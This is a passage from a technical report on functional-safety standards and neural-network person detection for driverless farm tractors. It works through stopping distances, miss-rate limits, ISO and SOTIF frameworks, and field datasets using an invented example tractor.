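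The calculation also assumes that people walk. An earlier edition of ISO 13855 excluded running (ISO, 2010). A child running at 4 m/s would cover almost 9 m while the tractor stopped on dry ground, which raises the required distance to 15 m. The walking speed seems too low for a machine that works around a family's home.

With a 17 m implement, the detector also has to cover a strip 24 m wide, which is the implement's width plus 3.5 m on either side for people walking in. The strip has to extend back alongside the tractor as far as the implement, so forward-facing cameras alone would not be enough.

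### Warning and hazard zones

These distances determine the size of the hazard and warning zones. The previous edition of ISO 18497 (ISO, 2018) defined the hazard zone as the area where movement of the machine or implement could injure someone, and the warning zone as the area from which a person might enter the hazard zone if nobody acts. It also required the machine to check that the hazard zone was clear before each movement.

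On dry ground at 15 km/h, the invented tractor's hazard zone must therefore extend at least 9.7 m ahead. The warning zone should give people time to react. The tractor and a walker approach each other at 5.8 m/s, so allowing two seconds to hear the horn and turn round adds 11.5 m and puts the zone's outer edge at about 21 m. If the tractor also slows to 5 km/h whenever someone is in the warning zone, it needs only 3.5 m to avoid a person who keeps walking towards it, so an early warning can replace many full stops with short slowdowns.

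Larger zones cause more unnecessary alarms, because they contain more things that the detector can mistake for a person and more people who are in no danger. A tractor with a 21 m warning zone will sound its horn at someone walking on the other side of a hedge. If it does this all day, people nearby may learn to ignore the horn.

Zones also depend on the hazard. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, which can injure people even if the robot doesn't touch them. The paper places the danger zone within 3 m of the robot and a monitored zone between 3 and 7 m.

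### The four detection failures

Clause 4.2.2 of the current ISO obstacle-protection standard requires designers to prevent four failures: missed detection, late detection, misclassification, and location errors. The standard also states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, so it can hardly require designers to eliminate these failures entirely. It lists typical causes, such as dust and sensor misalignment, but the engineer has to turn each failure into a measurable requirement.

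In the simplest case, failure to detect, the system never reports a person who is in the zone. The requirement must specify which people the system must detect, in which postures, and how much of them the crop may hide. If it covers only standing adults, a detector can meet it and still miss a child.

Each half-second of delay in detection leaves the invented tractor 2.9 m less in which to stop if the person is walking towards it. At three frames a second, waiting for three detections in a row can use up the entire 0.8-second reaction time before the system requests a stop. At ten frames a second, the same rule takes up to 0.3 seconds, which leaves at least half a second for processing, communication and brakes. Adam and colleagues concentrated on late detection because an earlier hazard analysis had found it to be the main danger when their robot changed rows. If the robot did not detect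 a worker until they were within 3.6 m, it might switch off its lamp too late. The analysis rated the consequence critical and the occurrence probable.

In a misclassification, the system detects something but assigns it to the wrong class. The consequences depend on how the machine responds to each class. If it stops for both people and rocks, confusing the two does no harm, but labelling a crouching person as weeds could be fatal. ISO also lists the opposite mistake, in which the system classifies harmless grass as an obstacle and causes a false stop.

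An error in location can be as dangerous as a missed detection. If the software places a person 2 m farther away than they are, the tractor brakes 2 m too late. If it places someone outside the hazard zone who is inside it, the tractor may not brake at all. A manufacturer can allow for small errors by enlarging the zone. Allowing for an error of 1 m extends the hypothetical tractor's hazard zone from 9.7 to 10.7 m.

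Any of the four counts as a miss if it prevents the tractor from stopping in time. For dry, level ground, the engineer can now write most of the requirement. When a person of any size, standing, kneeling or lying, comes within 10.7 m ahead of the tractor, the system must request a stop within 0.3 seconds and locate the person to within 1 m. The engineer still has to specify how often the system may fail to do so.

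### How many misses to allow

If every miss leads to a contact, the permitted miss rate is the tolerated number of contacts per hour divided by the number of encounters per hour. For example, a machine that has one encounter per 100 hours has 10,000 encounters in a million hours. If the tolerated rate is one contact per million hours, the detector may miss at most one encounter in 10,000.

The invented detector fails this requirement at every threshold in its table. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses 6 people per 1,000 encounters, which is 60 times the limit. A fleet of 1,000 tractors at that setting, each working 500 hours a year, would hit about 30 people annually. Even at 0.1, the detector misses ten times as many people as the requirement allows. The manufacturer therefore has to improve the detector, add another kind of sensor, or arrange the work so that fewer people enter the tractor's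 path.

The tolerated contact rate is a value judgement. At one contact per million hours, the same fleet would hit somebody every two years, and no measurement can establish whether that is acceptable. Someone also has to decide whether a contact that breaks an ankle counts the same as one that kills, and whether injuries avoided elsewhere can offset injuries from contacts. KAN reports that climbing on and off accounts for at least half of the accidents on manually operated farm machinery, and expects driverless machines to reduce these accidents significantly. Fewer operators might fall from cabs while more walkers are run over, and a combined injury count would not show that the walkers never agreed to this exchange.

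Whether to rely on people jumping out of the way is also partly a value judgement. If nine people in ten escape after a miss, the permitted miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and the invented detector just passes at its lowest threshold. But those who don't escape are likely to be very young, injured or asleep. An average miss rate can also hide the risk to such people. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a child lying down, a detector that misses one in ten of those children and nobody else still meets the one-in-10,000 target. A separate limit for each such group would be better.

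The detector also can't use up the whole allowance of tolerated contacts, because brakes occasionally fail and remote reviewers may restart a tractor that had stopped correctly. If half the allowance is reserved for these other causes, the detector's limit tightens to one miss in 20,000 encounters.

### How often people come near field machines

The encounter rate is the least certain number in the calculation, and the permitted miss rate is inversely proportional to it. One encounter per 1,000 hours, perhaps on a remote wheat field, would permit one miss in 1,000 encounters. One per hour, which seems modest for an orchard during picking, would permit one in a million. A detector that is good enough for the wheat field could therefore miss people 1,000 times too often for the orchard.

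Published measurements would settle much of this, but very few seem to exist. Car engineers can look up exposure grades for many driving situations in standard tables, such as those of the German carmakers' association, but no comparable table appears to exist for people near field machines. Shutske, a farm-safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told California's advisory committee that there isn't enough data to estimate the probability of incidents. American injury statistics only recently gained a way to record accidents with agricultural robots. Shutske proposed that manufacturers record what their machines encounter, how the safety functions perform, and any close calls, then pool the results anonymously by type of work and sensor.

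Accident-free operating hours are weak evidence of reliable detection. According to Precision Farming Dealer, Monarch reported more than 1,300 hours without an accident or close call, but the Californian authorities considered the dataset too small. If encounters occurred once per 100 hours, those hours would have included about 13 encounters. A detector that misses six people in 1,000 would have a better than 90% chance of detecting the person in all of them.

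Adam and colleagues filled the gap with assumptions. In their model, an "aware" person near the robot has a 50% chance of moving closer at each of the first two stages and a 30% chance of entering the danger zone, while a determined person always continues. An average detector, which recognises people with a probability of 0.4 at long range and 0.7 closer in, reduced the risk of injury about tenfold compared with having no detector. One with a probability of 0.99 at both ranges reduced it about a hundredfold. The hypothetical tractor needs a 10,000-fold reduction if every undetected encounter would end in contact. The results may be too favourable, because the model treats each detection attempt as independent, whereas a real network that misses someone once is likely to miss them again. The model is useful for comparing designs early on, but it can't be used to estimate how often people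 approach a robot.

Before selling a driverless machine, manufacturers could measure encounter rates by fitting its cameras to tractors with drivers. They would need people to review a sample of the footage, since the detector's own count would leave out everyone it missed. The measured rate might still be too low for driverless work, because people may keep their distance from a tractor with a driver but walk up to an empty one out of curiosity.

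## What functional-safety and automotive standards ask of a neural network

Under the risk assessment for the invented tractor, the control system must reach performance level e, and the detector may miss a person in at most one of 20,000 encounters. ISO 25119 and its counterpart for machinery in general, ISO 13849, contain detailed rules for reaching level e, but neither helps much with meeting the limit on misses.

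### What a performance level requires of the hardware

In ISO 13849, each performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the machine unable to perform its safety function. A function at level a may fail dangerously up to once in 10,000 hours, one at level d less than once in a million hours, and one at level e less than once in ten million hours (Lundteigen, 2026, *Machine Safety*). The limit applies to the whole chain from camera to brakes.

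Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by watching a machine. Engineers calculate it from the hardware's layout, the reliability of the parts and the effectiveness of the self-tests.

The standard defines five layouts, called categories. Categories B and 1 have one channel, a path from sensor through controller to brakes, and any break in it disables the function. Category 2 adds regular tests of that channel. In categories 3 and 4, a second channel keeps the function working after any single fault, and a category 4 design must also prevent undetected faults from accumulating.

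Engineers express the reliability of a channel as its mean time to dangerous failure. Suppose this is 80 years for the tractor's camera, 120 for its vision computer and 240 for its brake controller. The failure rates add up:

1/80 + 1/120 + 1/240 = 1/40

The channel's mean time to dangerous failure is therefore 40 years, which falls in the standard's "high" band of 30 to 100 years. At that rate, about 25 channels in a fleet with 1,000 of them would fail dangerously each year. The figure doesn't mean that a camera lasts for decades.

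Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect. The camera causes half of these failures, so if the tests detect 90% of its failures and 99% of those in the computer and brake controller, overall coverage is 94.5%. In Lundteigen's table, that coverage allows level d at best, even with two channels. Level e requires category 4 and coverage of about 99%, so the manufacturer would have to improve the camera's self-tests. That may be difficult, since the checks tried by Ingibergsson and colleagues failed to detect a partly covered lens. The personal-care-robot standard they used allows for sensors that can't reach level e, but the manufacturer then has to reduce the risk from the sensors' systematic failures as far as reasonably practicable.

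Two channels also help little if one event disables both. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives contamination, overheating and short circuits as examples. ISO 13849 scores countermeasures against such events out of 100, and a design in category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65 points. A designer could probably collect enough points from measures such as separate wiring and sealed housings while running the same network in both channels.

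ISO 25119 combines the same elements with a software requirement level, according to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards body. BUGSENG's *Functional Safety for Agricultural and Forestry Machinery* lists four of these levels, B, 1, 2 and 3.

### Software rules and learned weights

Software doesn't wear out. A programming error is there from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur, so a mean time to failure has little meaning. The standards therefore regulate how people write and check the software, with stricter rules as the required level rises. Verifysoft's *ISO 25119* describes the usual sequence, the V-model, in which developers work down from requirements through design to code, then back up through tests of each stage.

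This sequence depends on traceable requirements. Every safety requirement must lead to a part of the design, then to some code and a test, and an assessor must be able to follow the chain in both directions. An engineer can trace the rule that the tractor requests a stop within 0.3 seconds to a timer in the code, but nobody can trace the rule that it detects kneeling children to particular weights. The developer can instead trace that rule to training data, for example an instruction to collect 5,000 images of kneeling children at given distances in given crops, and then to a test on other images. This is still useful, but training data gives weaker assurance than code. Correct code carries out its rule every time, while 5,000 images only make it likely that the network has learned what they have in common. If the test fails, the developer has no faulty line to correct, so they add images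 and train again, which may also change the results for standing adults.

In a code review, a second person compares the program with its design and a set of coding rules. Reviewers can and should still do this for the software around the network, because a routine that swaps the red and blue values of each pixel could ruin a good detector's output. They can't review the weights this way. The closest human-readable equivalent to source code is the set of labels on the training images, which define what counts as a person. If the annotators skipped everyone more than half hidden by maize, training will have taught the network to treat such people as maize. A reviewer can find that mistake by checking a sample of the labels.

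Structural test coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Verifysoft, which sells a tool for measuring it, reports that software requirement levels 2 and 3 call for coverage of entry points, statements and branches. Full statement coverage means the tests have run every line at least once, and full branch coverage means they have taken every decision both ways. In ordinary software, measuring coverage reveals cases the tests missed, such as a rule for a raised implement that no test triggered. But a program that runs a neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image. Processing a single photograph of bare soil could run nearly all of its lines, so the tests could reach almost full coverage without including any images of people.

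One could count a network's units as branches, since in many networks each unit is either active or inactive for a given image. Testing each unit in both states is feasible, but the network's output depends on the combination of active units, and 1,000 units have more possible combinations than there are atoms in the universe.

### Level e with 60 misses per million hours

Suppose the tractor's hardware and conventional software reach level e, with fewer than 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses 6 people per 1,000 encounters. With one encounter per 100 hours, it misses 60 people per million hours, at least 600 times the rate of dangerous hardware and software failures. If misses counted as failures, the tractor would reach only level a.

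A certificate for level e could still be correct, because ISO 25119 covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour", and an engineer identifies a malfunction by comparing behaviour with a specification. If the specification is a miss rate, a detector that misses six in 1,000 people may be meeting it, in which case those misses are not malfunctions.

In 2016, Ingibergsson and colleagues expected a second standard, the draft ISO 18497, to fill the gap. They argued that a detection algorithm would be acceptable if its developers followed good coding practice and it performed as the draft proposed. The 2024 edition did not fill the gap, because its annex on detection performance is informative and sets no requirements.

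### How carmakers divided the problem

Carmakers met this gap earlier. Their functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, also covers only malfunctions. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* notes that it omits situational awareness and the intended function itself. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO published a preliminary version in January 2019, partly because carmakers needed a safety standard that suited machine learning, according to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022).

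ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which can be in the specification or the performance. The specification is insufficient if, for example, nobody considered that people might lie down in a field. If the developers considered it but the camera's resolution is too low to show someone lying 10 m away, the insufficiency is in the performance. Either kind can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition, such as dust, exposes it.

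The standard sorts scenarios into four areas. These examples are for the invented tractor:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult stands on bare soil at midday, and tests show that the detector finds them | The sun is low and straight ahead, and tests show that the detector misses people |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested a beekeeper in a white suit, but the detector would find one | Nobody has noticed that the detector misses people carrying a sheet of roofing |

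Developers have to shrink the two unsafe areas. They first use analysis and testing to find unknown unsafe scenarios, which then become known. They then reduce the risk in the known ones, for example by adding radar or programming the tractor not to drive towards a low sun. They can count the scenarios in the known areas but can only estimate how many are left in the unknown ones.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that the hazard analysis extends beyond the detector to foreseeable misuse and badly designed interfaces, whereas the analysis in ISO 26262 covers only electrical and electronic failures. If the risk is too high, the developers modify the function and then use tests to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the invented tractor, the analysis would have to include a remote reviewer who restarts it too quickly.

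*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that it isn't enough for an autonomous vehicle to be safe within defined conditions, because something must also keep it from operating outside them. Without a driver, this task falls to the vehicle by default. The objection applies fully to an unattended tractor. If the manufacturer declares the tractor safe only in clear air, the tractor must be able to recognise fog.

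ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It sets out a life cycle that runs from safety requirements through data, design and testing to monitoring in use and retraining. One annex lists the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another discusses what could count as a software unit inside a neural network. The committee decided it could not set detailed requirements because AI has too many uses and changes too fast. Each manufacturer therefore has to make its own argument that its system is safe.

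### A worked example with stop signs

In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which illustrates the process by following a stop-sign detector through one pass of the life cycle. The steps would be the same for a person detector, although signs are easier to detect because the law fixes their shape and colour and they don't change posture.

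Hawkins first defines the inputs by describing both the roads and weather in which the car must be safe and the images, including their size and resolution. A filter ahead of the network may reject images that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state.

The safety requirements start from a vehicle-level analysis, which sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs along the way gives a permissible miss rate per sign, the same calculation that gave the tractor its limit per encounter. Hawkins then takes into account that each sign appears in many frames and that the car needs room to brake on a bad road. The network must therefore correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m. It must also place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

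A person detector would need a stricter version of the 95% rule. Suppose a test route has 20 signs, each visible in 100 frames. A detector that finds 19 of them in every frame and never finds the twentieth scores exactly 95%. That detector passes if the figure is an average over all signs, even though it would miss the same sign on every drive. The false-detection requirement is also unclear. The network must not report a sign that isn't there "with a probability > 99% per frame", which might refer to the network's confidence or to the share of frames without errors. If it refers to the share of frames, a detector that processes ten frames a second could report a false sign about every ten seconds.

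Hawkins then translates the requirements into a target that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. Average precision summarises precision across the range of recall, and mean average precision is its mean over the types of sign. A detection counts only if the reported box overlaps the true one enough. The network must achieve 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign, and obstruction of up to 50%.

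Hawkins cautions that developers must understand how such a composite reflects each safety requirement, and must justify the 0.90. This would be hard for a person detector, because the measure covers many thresholds while a machine in the field runs at one. Two detectors could both score 0.90 and miss very different numbers of people at the threshold the manufacturer chose. The tractor's manufacturer would do better to limit the miss rate at that threshold and set a separate limit for false stops.

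The fourth step sets requirements for the data. The images must resemble those from the car's camera and show signs used on British roads. Every label must enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part. Each type of sign needs the same number of samples, and the data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions.

That last requirement involves six conditions with three or four settings each, which gives 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, while the dataset has about 52,000 images. Some combinations can't occur, but the real images are very unlikely to have covered all the others even once.

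Hawkins shows how a developer deals with such shortfalls. The images came from German roads and a different camera, so the developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use and checked that the two cameras were comparable. They merged some wildlife warning signs into one class because they had too few images of them. They also had too few images of heavy rain, so they used generative AI to produce more, and people checked a random sample. These steps are reasonable for a demonstration, but merging rare classes would be dangerous for a person detector if it hid the few images of children in tall crops among thousands of images of standing adults in a single "person" class.

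The developers started the network from weights trained for an autonomous truck because the scenes were similar. They trained many candidates, discarded those that failed on internal test data, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They logged the reasons for each decision.

People not involved in development then prepared separate verification data, with extra images of difficult combinations such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. This setting describes how strongly software altered the images, so someone still has to work out what it means in metres of visibility. If the car must handle thicker fog, Hawkins suggests more data, a different design, or a limit on the fog in which it may drive.

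The example assumes that other work covers hardware faults, and it stops before the network is installed in a car. Its figures are illustrative. A tractor manufacturer can use its reasoning, which goes from an acceptable number of misses to an instruction about which images to collect. An assessor can challenge each step without examining the network's weights.

### Standards that are not tied to cars

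ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies to any industry. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. It classifies AI by technology class and usage level. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I technology. They are not sufficient for Class II, but additional methods can establish the necessary properties. No known methods can establish those properties for Class III. At usage level A1, the AI makes decisions within a safety function, and at A2 it works within one without deciding anything automatically. At level B, it helps engineers develop the function. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D the design isolates it completely.

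The hypothetical tractor's detector is at level A1, the most demanding use, and belongs in Class II if its manufacturer can find adequate methods. The scheme doesn't specify which methods are adequate, but it allows the network to move down to level C if a conventional device provides the protection. A weeding robot that travels at 3 km/h could use a pressure-sensitive bumper. If its brakes take hold 0.1 s after contact and slow it by 3 m/s², it stops in about 20 cm, which a soft bumper can absorb. The tractor needs about 6 m to stop from 15 km/h, so a bumper can't replace the protection its network provides.

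TS 22440, a specification that will set requirements, is in preparation. BSI says it is needed because the general functional-safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Manufacturers will have to use it together with the functional-safety standard for their industry, which for tractors is ISO 25119.

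UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. It lists many topics that the manufacturer must either address in the case or justify leaving out. It sets no pass mark for detection and prescribes no design. The manufacturer must also choose indicators that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold once the product is in use. For the tractor, an obvious indicator is the encounter rate, because the permitted miss rate depends on it.

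### Revisions under way in late 2026

Committees are revising or extending most of these documents:

| Document | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25119, parts 1 and 2 | Functional safety of farm machinery | Second committee draft, ballot opened 28 October |
| ISO 25119, part 3 | Its hardware and software rules | Committee draft, comments closed 4 July |
| ISO 26262, part 1 | Functional safety of cars | Second working draft, March |
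| ISO 21448 | SOTIF for cars | Working draft, study began 3 July |
| ISO 6135 | SOTIF for earth-moving machinery | Committee draft, consultation opened 19 May |
| ISO 8800, part 2 | AI safety in cars | New project, registered 7 October |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, part 3 | Examples of AI in safety functions | Committee draft, comments closed 11 April |

The revision of ISO 25119 will probably not close the gap, because ISO's draft of part 1, *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry — Safety-related parts of control systems*, still covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The working draft of ISO 21448 remains a road-vehicle standard, but it includes remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, which would be relevant to the people who review images from a stopped tractor.

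The closest off-road equivalent is ISO's draft *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which covers machines such as diggers and bulldozers. It follows ISO 21448 closely but excludes machines that keep learning during operation. A person detector with frozen weights would be within its scope, so the committee evidently regards frozen networks as a SOTIF problem, regardless of how European law interprets "self-evolving". These projects include no such draft for farm machinery.

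### What a field-machine maker can borrow

The stated scope of ISO/PAS 8800 is series-production road vehicles, and ISO 21448 applies to the same vehicles. A tractor manufacturer therefore can't claim that its machine conforms to either standard, but it can use their methods and explain in its safety case how it adapted them.

The search for triggering conditions transfers well to field machinery. The manufacturer has to consider dust, tall crops and mud on the lens instead of wet tarmac and oncoming headlights, but the four areas and the work of shrinking the unsafe ones are the same. Known unsafe scenarios are easier to deal with on a farm, because a tractor can usually wait. A farmer who can't drive towards a low sun loses part of an evening's work, but a car with the same restriction would be hard to sell.

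Finding the unknown unsafe scenarios is much harder with a small fleet. The invented fleet of 1,000 tractors has only about 5,000 encounters a year. If a certain combination of clothing and crop causes a miss in one encounter out of 10,000, there is a 60% chance that the fleet will not come across it in the first year. A carmaker whose 100,000 cars each pass ten pedestrians a day would come across something equally rare about 100 times a day. The tractor manufacturer therefore has to stage more scenarios or share data with competitors, and it has less reason to trust a first year without misses.

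Training first on the cars' images of pedestrians can help, as starting from the truck's weights did for the stop-sign detector. But most people in those images are upright and on pavements, so the images would not meet a requirement that data resemble the view from the tractor's own cameras in its own crops.

Car standards offer the least help with implements. A carmaker controls the whole vehicle, and the view from its cameras hardly changes after production. A farmer can hitch a different company's cultivator to the tractor every week, and each one may block a different part of the rear view, raise more dust and lengthen the stopping distance. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) lists the industry's three main open questions: how to divide responsibility between tractor and implement, how to evaluate sensors, and how to define functional safety when there is no driver.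 CEMA and the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation, an industry association that works on common electronics standards, both have project groups on autonomy. A rule in the earth-moving draft could help, because it applies the draft's processes again whenever someone adapts an existing system to conditions its designers did not envisage. A tractor manufacturer could treat every new type of implement as such a change and allow autonomous work only with the types it has analysed.

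Little published agricultural work applies ISO 21448. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) comes closest. It proposes a framework for describing the conditions in which a farm machine has to perceive its surroundings and stay within its field, drawing on ISO 21448, ISO 18497 and ISO 34503, the automotive standard for describing operating conditions. An ISO 21448 analysis needs such a description first, because developers can't sort scenarios into safe and unsafe until they have decided which ones the machine may meet.

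## Covering the operating conditions with data

The detection requirement applies in every condition for which the manufacturer declares the tractor safe. The manufacturer therefore has to write down those conditions and check that the training and test data cover them. Clause 4.2.2 of ISO's obstacle-protection standard is a good starting point because it lists 18 typical causes of missed or late detection, 4 of misclassification and 6 of errors in location.

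Many of these causes of missed detections are ordinary engineering problems that engineers can test for in a workshop, such as vibration that moves a sensor out of line, a processor slowed by other programs, or an erratic power supply. A few apply only to certain sensors. For example, a thermal camera may miss someone who is as warm as the background, but this doesn't affect a tractor with ordinary cameras. Most of the remaining causes are conditions in the scene. Crops, dust, fog or rain can hide people, and glare, darkness or dirt on the lens can make them hard to see. People may also be small, move fast or wear clothes the colour of the field.

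One of the 28 causes of misclassification is a model that can't interpret the scene well enough, for example because of its "training or validation". For a neural network, this cause may matter more than the other 27. Dust, for example, causes a miss only because the network hasn't learned to recognise people in it, unless the dust is too thick for anyone to see through. To find such gaps in what the network has learned, an engineer has to compare the operating conditions with the training data.

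### Eight conditions for the invented tractor

Suppose the invented tractor has only cameras. The causes that describe the scene then suggest a table like this one:

| Condition | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Overcast | High sun | Low sun ahead | Night, with work lights |
| Air | Clear | Rain | Fog | Dust |
| Ground | Dry soil | Wet soil | Stubble | Weeds or cover crop |
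| Lens | Clean | Film of dust | Water drops | Spot of mud |
| Person's size | Toddler | Older child | Small adult | Large adult |
| Posture | Standing | Crouching or kneeling | Sitting | Lying |
| Clothing | High-visibility | Bright | Dark | Soil-coloured |
| Share of body hidden | None | Up to 30% | 30 to 70% | Over 70% |

The manufacturer can restrict the first four conditions but not the last four. For example, it can forbid work in fog if the tractor can recognise fog, but it can't prevent a toddler from lying down in the stubble. The standard also requires the system to restrict adjustments outside the manufacturer's limits, so a farmer shouldn't be able to override a ban on working in fog.

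Each value needs a measurable boundary. "Low sun ahead" could mean the sun is less than 15° above the horizon and within 30° of the direction of travel, which the tractor can calculate from the time, its position and its heading. Even then, one value covers a range of situations. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested how well a deliberately altered stop sign was detected in sun glare and found that small changes in the sun's height could profoundly affect the result. Results with the sun at 12° may therefore be a poor guide to performance at 5°.

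### Combinations and pairs

Eight conditions with four values each give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. A team staging one encounter every five minutes for eight hours a day would need 683 days to try each combination once, and some combinations require fog, which the team can't schedule. The table also leaves out distance, slope, the implement and the person's movement. Adding these, with four values each, would bring the total to nearly 17 million.

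Pairwise coverage is a much smaller task. It requires the data to include every pair of values from two different conditions at least once, such as dust with a lying person, or low sun with dark clothing. The eight conditions can be paired in 28 ways, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 pairs of values in total. Each encounter covers 28 of them, and 32 well-chosen encounters are enough to cover them all. A few pairs, such as dust over wet soil, hardly ever occur, and the manufacturer can exclude them if it records why.

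Covering only pairs assumes that one or two conditions cause most failures. If the detector misses people only when they are lying down in dusty air with the sun low, a set that covers every pair may never include that case. The table contains 3,584 such triples, and 32 encounters can cover at most half of them. With 256 encounters, a team could cover every triple but not every group of four. One of the most extreme failures in the 2026 driving study occurred when an altered stop sign was combined with severe fog and low light.

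Covering a pair once also doesn't show that the detector is reliable under those conditions, because a detector that misses half of all lying people in dust has an even chance of passing a single trial. Pairwise coverage is best used to find gaps in a dataset. The developer tags each encounter with its eight values, counts the pairs separately in the training and test data, and collects more where the count is zero or low. The developer should count encounters rather than images, since 200 frames of one person kneeling in stubble record only one encounter.

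### The NREC orchard dataset

The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University made an early attempt to cover such conditions. Between 2013 and 2015, its researchers recorded people from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard, both moving at about 5 mph (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, 2017). Volunteers stood, crouched, climbed ladders and walked across the vehicle's path, while mannequins took their place for falling and lying down.

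The dataset has 76,662 labelled images with people and another 122,395 without. Although the images with people outnumber the combinations in the tractor's table, the whole dataset consists of 455 videos and shows only 11 people. Neighbouring images are nearly identical because they were taken at 7.5 frames a second.

The team compared its own detector with leading ones from street scenes, after training all of them on the orchard images. The score is an average detection rate. It gives the percentage of labelled people detected, averaged over several false-alarm rates and several rules for how closely the reported box must match the labelled one. RPN+BF and MS-CNN were top performers on two street benchmarks:

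| People in the test images | RPN+BF | MS-CNN | NREC's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, except those over 70% hidden | 44.2 | 54.6 | 59.4 |
| Less than 30% hidden | 52.1 | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| 30 to 70% hidden | 31.8 | 40.9 | 47.2 |
| Over 70% hidden | 9.9 | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| Typical postures | 48.8 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Falling, lying or on a ladder | 14.0 | 19.1 | 41.1 |
| Small in the image | 15.7 | 30.3 | 47.6 |

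These scores are old, and current networks should do much better. They also describe single images, so one can't convert them into misses per encounter. Even the strictest false-alarm rate in the average, one per 1,000 images, means a false alarm about every two minutes, whereas the invented tractor has 15 false stops in 100 hours at a threshold of 0.5. The differences between groups are still informative. MS-CNN detected people in typical postures three times as often as people in unusual ones, which matters because someone who has fallen is the least able to get out of the way.

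People who appear small in the image are mostly more than about 20 m away. The tractor needs a detection range of only 10.7 m on dry, level ground but more than 35 m on a wet slope, and these detectors were much weaker at that distance. Higher-resolution cameras would help, since NREC's images were only 720 by 480 pixels. All the detectors except the weakest also found moving people more easily than still ones, partly because the moving people were less often hidden.

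The tests also show that performance in one crop poorly predicts performance in another. Trained on apples alone, NREC's detector scored 61.1 on apples and 41.9 on oranges. Trained on oranges alone, it scored 52.0 on oranges and 43.4 on apples. Training on both crops raised the scores to 59.1 on oranges and 65.8 on apples. Adding street images to the orchard data lowered the overall score slightly, so a tractor manufacturer should not expect such images to make up for a missing crop.

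### Field datasets since then

*FieldSAFE* (2017) has a wider range of obstacles, but its two hours of recordings come from one Danish field on one October day. The obstacles include adult and child mannequins, and four people walked in random patterns in front of a mowing tractor, sometimes stopping to sit or lie down. These recordings would cover the posture and size conditions in the invented tractor's table fairly well, but would barely cover light, air and ground.

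In *A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection*, Nousi, Mpampis and colleagues (2022) used a Robotti field robot to measure how well a detector trained on everyday photographs works in a field. It found 55% of the people. Further training on empty field images alone, which are easy to film and need no labels, reduced false alarms but left this figure almost unchanged. Further training on field images that included people, mixed with the original photographs, raised it to 70%. The dataset has only 158 images with people. The team deleted 13 others because they showed people who didn't want to take part, so privacy law can remove the unplanned encounters that are most important for a safety test.

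Newer studies use better networks but do not always have more people in their data. In *Enhanced obstacle detection for intelligent agricultural machinery via transfer learning*, Wan, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 406 images of obstacles in seven classes, in one Chinese city in two months. Their detector reached an average precision of 0.934 across the classes but only 0.883 for people, lower than for any other class except wire poles.

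*Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) instead uses a network that learns what an unobstructed field looks like and flags anything unusual, which avoids having to collect images of every kind of person. The network was trained on 5,400 obstacle-free images of rapeseed, and the test includes a new crop, maize. But the test obstacles are mostly objects such as tarpaulins, hoses and fence posts, with "occasional human presence", so the results can't establish a miss rate for people.

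*HRI* (2025), a British test procedure from the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), also uses recorded images. The developer runs the detector on a public set of field images and records how many of the labelled people it finds. The detector must pass before the robot moves on to tests with live participants, but the procedure sets no pass mark. It suggests that each project choose its own, for example 90% of labelled people found. That mark would be reasonable for screening early prototypes, but a detector that met it could still miss one labelled person in ten. Developers could also train on the public images, deliberately or by accident, which would make the result a poor measure of how the detector performs on new images.

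### People and labels missing from the data

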